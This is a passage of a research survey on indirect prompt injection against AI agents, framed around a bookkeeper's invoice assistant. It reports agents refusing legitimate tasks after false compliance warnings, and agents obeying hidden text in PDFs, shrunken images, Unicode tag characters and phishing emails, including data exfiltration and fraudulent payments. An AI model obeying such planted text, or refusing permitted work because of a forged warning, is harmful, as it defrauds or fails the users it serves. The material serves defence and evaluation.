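| Progent, which adjusts tool permissions as it goes | 7% | 6% | 2% |
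| DRIFT, which checks departures from a plan | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing many of the tasks. Here it stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, so it scored the same as an agent that takes no action.

This is a harsh test for CaMeL because every task breaks its central assumption that the agent can plan ahead. The researchers also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask could not finish the tasks. In real use, the bookkeeper could answer a question and the assistant could carry on. The results show how these defences handle unpredictable work without supervision. The defences may be much more useful for routine jobs.

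AgentDyn mostly uses a fixed attack text from AgentDojo, which newer models have probably seen in training. Fixed text also makes defences harder to test, because a filter can learn to recognise the wording without recognising attacks in general. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024 and intended AgentDojo as a framework for new attacks, but many later studies just used the attacks included with it.

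*AutoDojo* replaces the fixed text with an attacker that revises its text after seeing which attempts succeed. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, so it is weaker than the adversary in a full adaptive test. Its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was still 28.0%, up from 0% with the fixed text. Five of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero on that model, but only Progent among them did the same against the revised attacks. On AgentDyn, however, Progent was one of the defences that prevented most of the useful work.

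### Attacks that make an agent refuse

An attacker may want the agent to do nothing. For example, an email might falsely claim that a supplier's account is under investigation, and the assistant might then refuse to draft a payment due that day. AgentDojo's attack success rate counts unwanted actions, so it would not include this refusal. The refusal would appear only as lower utility under attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues treat as a measure of resistance to denial-of-service attacks.

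Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured this directly with 51 tasks. Each task had a normal version and a version with a false compliance warning in a document or note that the agent would read. The official records were the same in both, so the agent should have completed the task either way. The table shows how often an agent completed the normal version but not the one with the warning, both with the original prompt and with an added instruction to put caution first.

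| Model | Original prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini was the hardest model to stop with the original prompt and the easiest with the cautious one. It completed 96% of the normal tasks with both prompts. The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear, because that model also completed fewer normal tasks when told to be cautious. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

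Some agents seemed to react more to the language of a warning than to the risk. In seven document tasks with a real legal restriction, DeepSeek always held back when the text was worded as a warning, but never when it stated the same restriction as plain facts. This difference did not appear in a set of publishing tasks, so the pattern may not be general.

Xiao also tried telling the agents to check a warning against official records or the underlying content before refusing, and labelled each source with how much to trust it. Compared with the cautious prompt, completion on 15 document tasks with false warnings rose from 13% to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging the labels did little to restore the attack, apparently because the agents still checked the records. When Xiao changed the records themselves, the agents refused at least 93%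 of the time, which was correct given what the records then said.

For the bookkeeper, the equivalent check would be to look in the accounting system for a block on the supplier. This requires a record that the attacker can't edit. Xiao also supplied the trust labels by hand, whereas a real system would have to produce them reliably by itself.

An agent that learns to question warnings must still respect real ones. In the publishing tasks, Xiao included genuinely confidential material from a source labelled as untrustworthy. Across the three models, the agents disclosed it in nine of 21 cases with the original prompt and in six of 21 with the checking procedure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

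## Files and pages that show people one thing and models another

The bookkeeper has probably opened the supplier's PDF and looked at the total before attaching it. The ingestion layer then converts the file for the model, and the converted version can contain a different total even when the PDF viewer and the converter both work as designed.

### Why a page and its text can differ

A PDF viewer draws a page by placing shapes from a font at particular points, and it doesn't need to know which letter each shape represents. An extractor, the part of a converter that recovers text, needs the letters and their order but not their appearance. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the two kinds of program therefore rely on different parts of the same file.

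Files can store text separately from the picture on the page. A scanned contract can carry an invisible layer of text to make it searchable, and a PDF can record which letters its shapes stand for so that a screen reader can read them aloud. The PDF standard doesn't require the picture and the text to agree. A mismatch used to cause little worse than a failed search or garbled copy-and-paste, but a language model may now answer questions from the extracted text alone.

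Such systems assume a property that Liu and Ming call semantic integrity. Extraction is sound if the extracted text contains no material claim that is absent from what a person can read on the page or contradicts it. It is complete if the text omits nothing readable on the page whose absence would change the result of the task. On the invoice, an extra notice that the supplier has changed banks would be an addition, a different total would be a contradiction, and a missing "already paid" stamp would be an omission. What counts as material depends on the task, so a lost page number would matter to someone checking citations but not to the bookkeeper.

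People can also see things that the model misses. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that help investigators examine seized devices, uses the term "perception gap" for the mismatch between what the examiner sees and what the model receives. A model that receives only extracted text gets white text on a white background, which the examiner can't see, but not the words inside a photograph, which the examiner can read. If the examiner knows the case only through the model's report, both problems may go unnoticed.

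### Four families of gaps

Liu and Ming searched for places where a viewer and an extractor can produce different results, either because the PDF standard allows it or because software tolerates incomplete files. They generated test files, ran them through several PDF programs, and kept the 25 mismatches that were stable and had one identifiable cause. These fall into four families.

| Family | Gaps | What happens | Needs hidden text? |
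|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares that its visible characters stand for other text, and the extractor uses the declaration | No |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | The file contains text that the viewer does not visibly display | Yes |
| Reading-order split | 3 | The extractor returns the visible words in a different order from the one a person would follow | No |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | The font information is incomplete, and the extractor guesses the wrong characters | No |

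Fourteen of the 25 gaps work without a hidden passage, so a filter that removes invisible text doesn't stop them. For example, if an invoice is laid out in columns, an extractor that reads down instead of across could attach the wrong amount to "balance due", even though every word and number it returns is on the page. Gaps caused by font decoding tend to produce an altered or scrambled string, which gives an attacker less freedom than a hidden paragraph but can still corrupt a name or a reference number.

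### The same model behind different software

Liu and Ming first tested 16 PDF processing stacks, the libraries and services that developers use to display PDFs or extract their text. All of them had gaps, ranging from nine in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in the open-source library PDFium.

They then tested seven commercial AI services through their developer interfaces (APIs). Each test PDF came with an ordinary request to summarise it or answer a question about it. The planted material was harmless claims and answers, not commands, and an attack succeeded if the model presented this material as part of the document. Every service was vulnerable to between 12 gaps (Gemini 3) and 21 (GPT-5.4).

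A gap counted if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Of the 169 combinations of gap, service and type of task that met this threshold, 161 succeeded at least eight times. No model produced the planted material in 1,260 runs on matching files without the gaps.

The software that prepared the file mattered more than the model. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability, but all three had exactly the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's own API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A vendor's API and its web chat also gave different results, as these five services show:

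| Model | Gaps through the API | Gaps in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The problem also occurred with models run on one's own computer. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for running them, passed on the planted material for 16 and 17 of the gaps, respectively.

The main tests date from March 2026, and the vendors have since released newer models, so the exact counts are probably out of date. GPT-5.5 had three fewer gaps than GPT-5.4, but Liu and Ming attribute the change to the software that prepares the file rather than to the model itself. The three closed gaps all involved text placed off the page or shrunk to almost nothing.

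A model can also notice that text was hidden and use it anyway. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. One version of the PDF contained a sixth problem that appeared only in the extracted text. Both assistants solved it and remarked that it wasn't on the visible quiz. Neither assistant did this with the unmodified quiz.

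Neither assistant complied with the other hidden requests in the same PDF, including one for the assistant to identify itself. The sixth problem probably got through because solving one more equation looks like part of preparing an answer sheet. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The assistants' remarks would have helped a careful teacher. Breitinger and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the model's warning is specific enough to point the examiner to the error, and these remarks might have met that standard.

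### Images that change when they shrink

AI systems often shrink large images before the model receives them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* compares this to sampling a patterned ribbon as it moves past. If the ribbon has alternating black and white stripes, each one centimetre wide, and somebody records its colour every two centimetres, every sample may fall on a black stripe, making the record entirely black. More frequent samples would reveal the pattern.

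Shrinking an image can reveal a picture that was hidden at full size. A program that shrinks an image from 4,000 pixels square to 1,000 might keep every fourth pixel in each direction, which discards 15 out of every 16. The remaining pixels can form a picture that the discarded ones hid. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, which can have the same effect.

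In August 2025, researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, used this principle against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless, but the shrunken copy contained instructions, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. It did this without asking because the researchers had connected it to the automation service Zapier with a default configuration that approved every tool call.

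The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and an AI product called Genspark. They published demonstrations but no success rates. They had to work out which shrinking method each product used, so one image may not work on all of them.

Older research used image scaling against computer-vision systems that required a fixed image size, to make a classifier mislabel an image or to corrupt its training data. Trail of Bits refers readers to work by Quiring and colleagues for the details. The same weakness is more serious in an assistant with tools, because the shrunken image can contain written instructions.

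### Hidden text in web pages and emails

A web page's code can include text that the browser doesn't display, such as closed menus, labels for screen readers, descriptions for search engines, and text that the page's author deliberately made invisible. A program that extracts the page's text may pass all of this to the model. Emails often use the same code as web pages, so they can contain hidden text too.

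Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary letters and digits. Most fonts don't draw them, so a sentence written in them is usually invisible to readers. The sentence is still in the text that software copies, and Microsoft (2026) warns that an AI assistant may decode it and follow it.

Unicode tag characters have at least one legitimate use, in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft's first detector flagged every email that contained a tag character, so it kept catching harmless messages that used one of these emojis.

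In February 2026 the improved detector unexpectedly began to pick up a phishing campaign that peaked at 2.37 million messages a day. The sample that Microsoft examined contained no instructions for an AI. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. Invisible characters are therefore a good sign that something is wrong with an email, but not that anyone is attacking an AI assistant.

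### What the 2026 campaigns show

Security companies reported several campaigns against AI systems in 2026. These reports are good evidence that criminals are trying to exploit hidden text, but much weaker evidence that anyone has lost money as a result.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns. One used a fake documentation page for a piece of software. Hidden text told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the visible page offered human developers the same purchase. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

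Zscaler built its own agent and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four of the models made the payment in the first campaign. In the second campaign, no model accepted the fake site when it could compare it with the official one. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", which seems too strong for a sandbox test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks. SC Media also reports that none matched the requested amount. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns,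 but Zscaler's report doesn't establish any.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that in October the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. The visible part encouraged the recipient to open a password-protected attachment. Hidden text could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. Barracuda didn't give the size of the campaign. Its other examples included an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details.

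The email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign on 22 October that is even closer to the bookkeeper's situation. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as the target company's founders or chief executives, invented earlier replies to make the request look like part of a conversation, and offered a discount that was about to expire. They also used invisible styling and tag characters to hide instructions for AI agents that read email. These details show a serious attempt at fraud, but not that an agent obeyed the instructions or that a company paid.

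Attacks like this one seem to be a small part of what email security companies see. Earlier in 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote that overt commands to an AI made up less than 1% of the prompt injection they saw. Most hidden text was ordinary writing meant to make a malicious email look harmless to an AI filter. One scam contained text from an Adidas newsletter and another a passage from a romance novel, but Sublime's system caught both. Scholten and Filar (2026), also of Sublime, likewise report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the cases they see are attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools.

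This tactic is common. Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text by July, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). But that count doesn't show how often the tactic works. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine cases where it would. Companies that sell email protection also have a commercial reason to publicise attacks, and they may not learn about the ones their products miss.

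### Showing users what the model receives

Whenever software transforms an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing people a preview of the exact input the model receives, including in command-line tools. This should work well for a single photograph, because most people would notice writing that wasn't in the original. The company prefers a simpler fix, which is to limit the size of uploads and not shrink images at all.

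A preview helps only if it shows the version the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image while the model received a shrunken one, which could give users false confidence. Liu and Ming found a similar problem in the web chat for Kimi, a Chinese AI model. The chat displayed a record of the tool that had apparently extracted a PDF's text, but in one case the model's answer didn't match that record.

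Previews are much less useful for long documents. The bookkeeper would have to compare several thousand extracted words with the original, which would take longer than checking the invoice herself, and she could easily miss one changed digit in an account number. Tag characters would be invisible in the preview, as they are in the email, unless the software marked them. When an agent works unattended, no one will look at the previews.

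### Reading the page as a picture

The ingestion layer can instead turn each page into an image and have the model read the image. The model then never receives text that the viewer doesn't draw, and false mappings from displayed letters to text characters have no effect. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split PDFs, provided the service uses it every time.

Liu and Ming tested 25 gaps in Gemini's web chat. None worked on one-page files or when they padded the files to 40 and then 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched from reading pages as pictures to extracting their text, perhaps to save money, and it didn't tell the user. An attacker who knew about the switch could exploit it by sending a longer file.

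Pictures also bring back some of the problems with images. A model may read faint text that a person overlooks, as happened with the phone screens that misled agents but not their users. If the software shrinks the page image before the model receives it, the page could in principle appear to contain something different. A service that works only from pictures also loses information that a file's author included for good reasons, such as the chart descriptions that screen readers use.

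### Inspecting the file before extraction

Converting a PDF to plain text also destroys evidence, because a hidden sentence then looks the same as a visible one. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested whether a detector could do better by inspecting the file before conversion. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. They matched many of the harmless files to an attacked file made from the same original, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a type of document.

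Their best detector used both the structure of the file and the text inside it. On files it hadn't trained on, it caught 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. PromptGuard, a general filter that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the attacks. Detectors that used only the structure also did much worse than the combined one.

A false-alarm rate of 4% could still be a nuisance. If one file in a thousand contained an attack, a company would get about 40 false alarms for each real attack. The detector also did poorly on some hiding methods it wasn't trained on. For one of these, it scored the attacked file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian didn't test files from real use or attackers who adapt to the detector. Their attacks all added hidden instructions, so the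 results don't show whether the detector would detect reordered words or a false total.

Liu and Ming's scanner looks for structures that can make what a person sees differ from what a model receives, regardless of the file's text. It detected all 25 gaps, but they had written its rules for those same gaps, so this is little evidence of how well it would detect new ones. It also reported a high-confidence font problem in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers inspected 30 of these reports and found them all harmless. Most came from papers produced with TeX, a typesetting system. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look, not to block files automatically.

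Some extraction software already removes hidden text, with partial success. OpenDataLoader, a converter with built-in filters for this, still had 11 of the 25 gaps. Kimi's service usually dropped whole hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible line, which for the bookkeeper could be the end of an account number.

### Comparing the two views

The most direct test of semantic integrity is to turn the page into an image, recover the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare them with the text extracted for the model. Liu and Ming propose this as a long-term defence but haven't tested it.

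Speed is one obstacle. On the academic papers, turning pages into images and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per file on average, while the scanner took less than 0.3 seconds. A company could run the comparison only on files the scanner flags, but it would miss any gap the scanner doesn't detect.

Deciding which differences matter is also hard. Suppose OCR misreads one character in every 500. A page of 3,000 characters would then have about six innocent differences, and a changed digit in the account number would look like a seventh. Ignoring small differences would let the fraud through, while reporting all of them would flag almost every page. The software could require exact matches for amounts and account numbers, but it would need a way to identify which fields matter for the task. Similarly, a check that ignores word order to avoid false alarms about columns can't detect an attack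 that only rearranges the words.

Even a perfect comparison of what people see with what the model reads would accept a false claim that appears in both. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports a deception that didn't depend on hidden text. A supplier could do the same by printing a fraudulent account number in plain view on an invoice.

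## Cleaning and screening inputs

An application can clean or screen text just before adding it to the context. Cleaning, or sanitisation, removes or rewrites parts of the input, while screening allows or blocks the whole input. Developers can add both without retraining the model, but neither catches changes that a router makes later.

Suppose the supplier's email contains an invoice total, a due date, a request to pay within 30 days, and a planted instruction for the assistant. Each of the four main methods would give the model a different version of this email.

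| Method | What the model receives | What it can catch | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising characters and markup | The same words in a plainer form | Text hidden by encoding or styling | Layout and some special characters |
| Classifier | The whole email or none of it | Text that resembles known attacks | Everything in an email it wrongly flags |
| Removing instructions | The email without the planted instruction | Commands addressed to an AI | Helpful notes addressed to an AI |
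| Extracting fields | The total and the due date | Almost anything outside those fields | Anything nobody thought to ask for |

### Normalising characters and markup

Normalisation puts text into a standard form. A program might delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, and strip HTML markup. This removes instructions hidden in Unicode tag characters, which are invisible, but not instructions written in plain words.

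Cleaning an input usually loses little, but it can damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, so a filter that removes all of them would misspell ordinary words. Stripping markup can flatten a table so that it is no longer clear which amount belongs to which invoice. Like extracting text from a PDF, it can also destroy the evidence that a sentence was hidden, so a program should check for hidden text before stripping the markup.

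Normalisation also helps classifiers, which raise fewer false alarms on plainer text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested the classifier PIGuard on harmless passages from README files. PIGuard wrongly flagged 24.6% of the passages with their markup and 5.6% without it. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's simulated tool outputs cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

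The format of the input also affects which attacks a classifier catches. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same web pages as HTML code, as simplified text, and as the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. GPT-OSS 20B found 73.7% of the attacks in its best single format, but 87.7% when a detection in any of the three counted. Checking all three would presumably also produce more false alarms.

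### Classifiers that flag a passage

A classifier scores how much a passage resembles an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the application drops the passage or stops the task. Otherwise the model receives the passage unchanged.

Liu tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text that an agent receives. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attack present and collected the 339 outputs. One classifier, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of these outputs. Because one flagged output is enough to stop a task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard also gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a routine confirmation of a password change. Even a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 10% of tasks that involve ten outputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰), if the errors were independent.

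Liu then adjusted each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of harmless inputs, and measured how many attacks it caught on three benchmarks. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Classifier | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
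| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team that chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks in this test. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. It wasn't trained on either, but its training data included instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

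The form of the training text seems to matter more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks from its training data when they appeared inside tool outputs, and 55.8% of the others.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a classifier. In Chen's tests on HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks but flagged 14.3% of harmless pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%. A small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained caught 98% and flagged 1.35%. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. But its training and test pages came from the same collection, so Liu's results suggest that it would do worse on pages from other sources.

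Screening can help even when the same model screens the input and performs the task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, it had flagged the page containing it in a separate test where its only job was to look for attacks.

### Why harmless documents contain instructions

Ordinary documents contain instructions, so a classifier has to work out whom an instruction is for and whether following it would serve the user. Invoices include requests to pay by a certain date, READMEs list the commands for installing a program, and web pages are full of buttons and help text with directions for visitors. The passage alone often doesn't contain enough information to judge an instruction. A request to forward an invoice to another address could be normal office business or an attempted theft.

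Chen and colleagues' data gives some idea of how often harmless text resembles an attack. Over about a year, a classifier and a set of search patterns flagged about 1.09 million suspicious pages that a real browser agent had read. Three language models checked each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes were that it was an attack. Only 5.3% of the pages met that threshold. The first stage was deliberately broad, and some votes were surely wrong, but most of the suspicious pages were apparently harmless.

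### One hostile document in 10,000

Attacks are rare among the documents that most assistants read, so even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 documents a day and one of them is hostile. The classifier catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

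Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about five hours a day to find one attack, and would probably start dismissing them without reading them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its current level.

Screening can still be worthwhile if a false alarm does little harm. If the company blocks every flagged document, it loses about 105 harmless documents for each attack it stops, so blocking is worthwhile when an attack does more than 105 times as much damage as losing a harmless document. A fraudulent payment of €50,000 easily meets that test if a false alarm means the bookkeeper types in one invoice by hand, but an attack on an assistant that summarises newsletters probably doesn't.

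The classifier still misses 5% of attacks. If each email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would get one through on average.

### Removing instructions

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) try to preserve more of a tool's output by deleting only instructions to an AI system. Their program labels each token as part of such an instruction or not, then deletes the ones it labels as instructions. It doesn't try to judge whether an instruction is malicious. It should leave a supplier's request to pay within 30 days, because that is addressed to a person.

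The program deliberately uses a small language model that can't follow instructions, because a more capable model could obey the attacker's text while cleaning it. Despite that risk, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite each tool output without the suspected attack.

Das and colleagues trained their first version on 4,000 samples of ordinary text that GPT-4 had labelled. For the second, they added 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing attacks. The table shows how the second version changed the results on AgentDojo under one fixed attack.

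| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% → 77% | 47% → 64% | 34.7% → 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% → 85% | 82% → 79% | 5.0% → 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% → 74% | 65% → 59% | 16.0% → 0.8% |

The effect on useful work is small and inconsistent. With 97 tasks, a difference of four or five percentage points is only about four or five tasks. A detector that blocked whole outputs reduced the attack success rate to zero, but GPT-4o then completed only 7% of tasks when there was no attack.

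Removing instructions doesn't remove other harmful content. On BIPIA, the first version cut the overall attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%, but the rate on questions about code fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%. The program had deleted the instructions and left the malicious code beside them. It would also leave in a false notice of new bank details.

Cleaning can also remove useful text. CommandSans is designed to delete instructions like the notes in a software project that tell coding agents how to run its tests. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that such a tool might also delete legal or financial language, for example what a party "shall" do. This is only a hypothesis, and Das and colleagues did not test these kinds of documents.

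Accuracy can also depend on where the injected instruction is in the document. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), one method removed at least 94.7% of the instructions at the end of a document when it used its best model, but for some attacks it removed at most 67.8% of those at the start or in the middle.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cleans text only when it seems to be influencing the agent. Before the agent acts, the system reruns the step with the outside content replaced or cleaned, without carrying out any actions. If the proposed action depends on that content in a suspicious way, the system removes the instructions from the content, keeps the relevant facts and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, and agents completed an average of 76.1% of tasks while under attack. The system wrongly intervened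 in 2% to 5% of harmless cases, and the extra runs take time.

### Removal combined with a check on destinations

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) pairs a sanitiser with a check on where an agent sends money or data. The sanitiser uses fixed rules instead of a model to remove forged role markers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The last rule would remove genuine notices of new bank details as well as fraudulent ones.

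The destination check then compares the destination of each payment or message with the user's request and the structured data that tools returned. It refuses a payment to an account number that appears only in the body of an email. A local language model can restore some of the refused calls, but never one whose destination was in text that the sanitiser removed.

Lim and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's four settings, with 2,847 attacked pairs in total. The average attack success rate fell from 30.5% to zero. The share of tasks that agents completed rose from 41.7% to 47.4% under attack and fell from 54.0% to 52.2% without an attack.

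The destination check seems to have provided most of the security. On one model, it kept the attack success rate at zero by itself. Adding the sanitiser mainly helped the agent keep working, raising the share of tasks completed under attack by about ten percentage points in both the Slack and travel settings. This gain may be smaller against other attacks, because one of the sanitiser's rules matches the wrapper around AgentDojo's standard attack. The sanitiser also kept the local model from approving a payment to the attacker's account, which the model had done when the sanitiser was absent.

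The researchers also replayed attacks that others had optimised against undefended agents or other defences. The average success rate was at most 1.4% in each set. These are better tests than the standard attack, but nobody had adapted the attacks to SPILLWAY itself. The main measure also counts only actions sent to the wrong destination, so it would not count false information sent to the right person.

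### Extracting only the fields a task needs

The most drastic method discards everything that the task doesn't require. In Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, the model first specifies the data it expects from a tool, along with its format and limits. A language model then extracts only matching values from the output. For the bookkeeper's invoice, these might be an amount, a date and an account number, and a planted instruction fits none of those formats.

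Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the full text. For these, a second module gives the text to the model and checks whether the text triggers a tool call. If it does, a language model removes the part that seems to have triggered it.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules together on AgentDojo. The table shows the results with and without the modules under the strongest of three fixed attacks.

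| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62% → 48% | 56% → 52% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 29% | 35% → 26% | 22.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% → 45% | 66% → 47% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

The attacks almost never succeeded, but Qwen3 also lost nearly half its useful work. Much of that loss came from the second module, which misclassified ordinary data as triggers and deleted it. With extraction alone and access to the whole conversation, Qwen3 completed 72% of tasks without an attack, and the average attack success rate was only 0.7%. A company using this method would probably do better to start with extraction alone.

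Extraction also drops facts that nobody expected. If the bookkeeper's assistant asked only for the amount, date and account number, it would miss a note on the invoice saying that the company had already paid. A fraudulent account number also has the same format as a genuine one, so extraction would let it through. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say no comprehensive benchmark measures it.

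### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from tests with fixed attacks, which were written before the attacker had seen the defence. A real attacker can change the text after a failure and needs to succeed only once. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and a higher chance if they use feedback from failed attempts to improve the text.

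Chen and colleagues compared unchanged and revised attacks on 1,024 tasks with seven models. Attacks copied unchanged from real web pages succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each attack over as many as 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

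Dedicated defences have done poorly in similar tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

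These tests give the attacker a lot of help. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A supplier who attacks by sending one PDF may never learn why the attack failed. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on it in private, so keeping the defence secret offers little protection.

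CommandSans has had a partial adaptive test. Expert attackers had its source code but not the trained model's weights, and could see which words it removed from their emails. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the defence. Das and colleagues then trained the second version to resist some of the successful attacks, but did not have the experts test it. The experts' results are encouraging, but they cover only one simple email agent and 360 submissions.

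### Tests that measure something else

A defence can also look good because the attack never reaches the agent. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for agents that use email, files and databases. A fault in the test software stopped 39 of the 43 planted attacks from reaching the agent, but the software gave no warning and counted all 43 as attempts. If these had been the only attacks and the other four had all got past a defence, the benchmark would have reported a 9% success rate even though every attack that reached the agent worked.

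A low attack success rate can also reflect an incompetent agent, as it sometimes did on AgentDojo. In Shaw's tests, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B produced no valid tool calls on ten trivial tasks, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

Benchmark errors can also make the risk look too high. The benchmark Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required the same tool. When Shaw checked what the agents had done with the tools in 258 recorded runs, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so it isn't clear how common these errors are in others.

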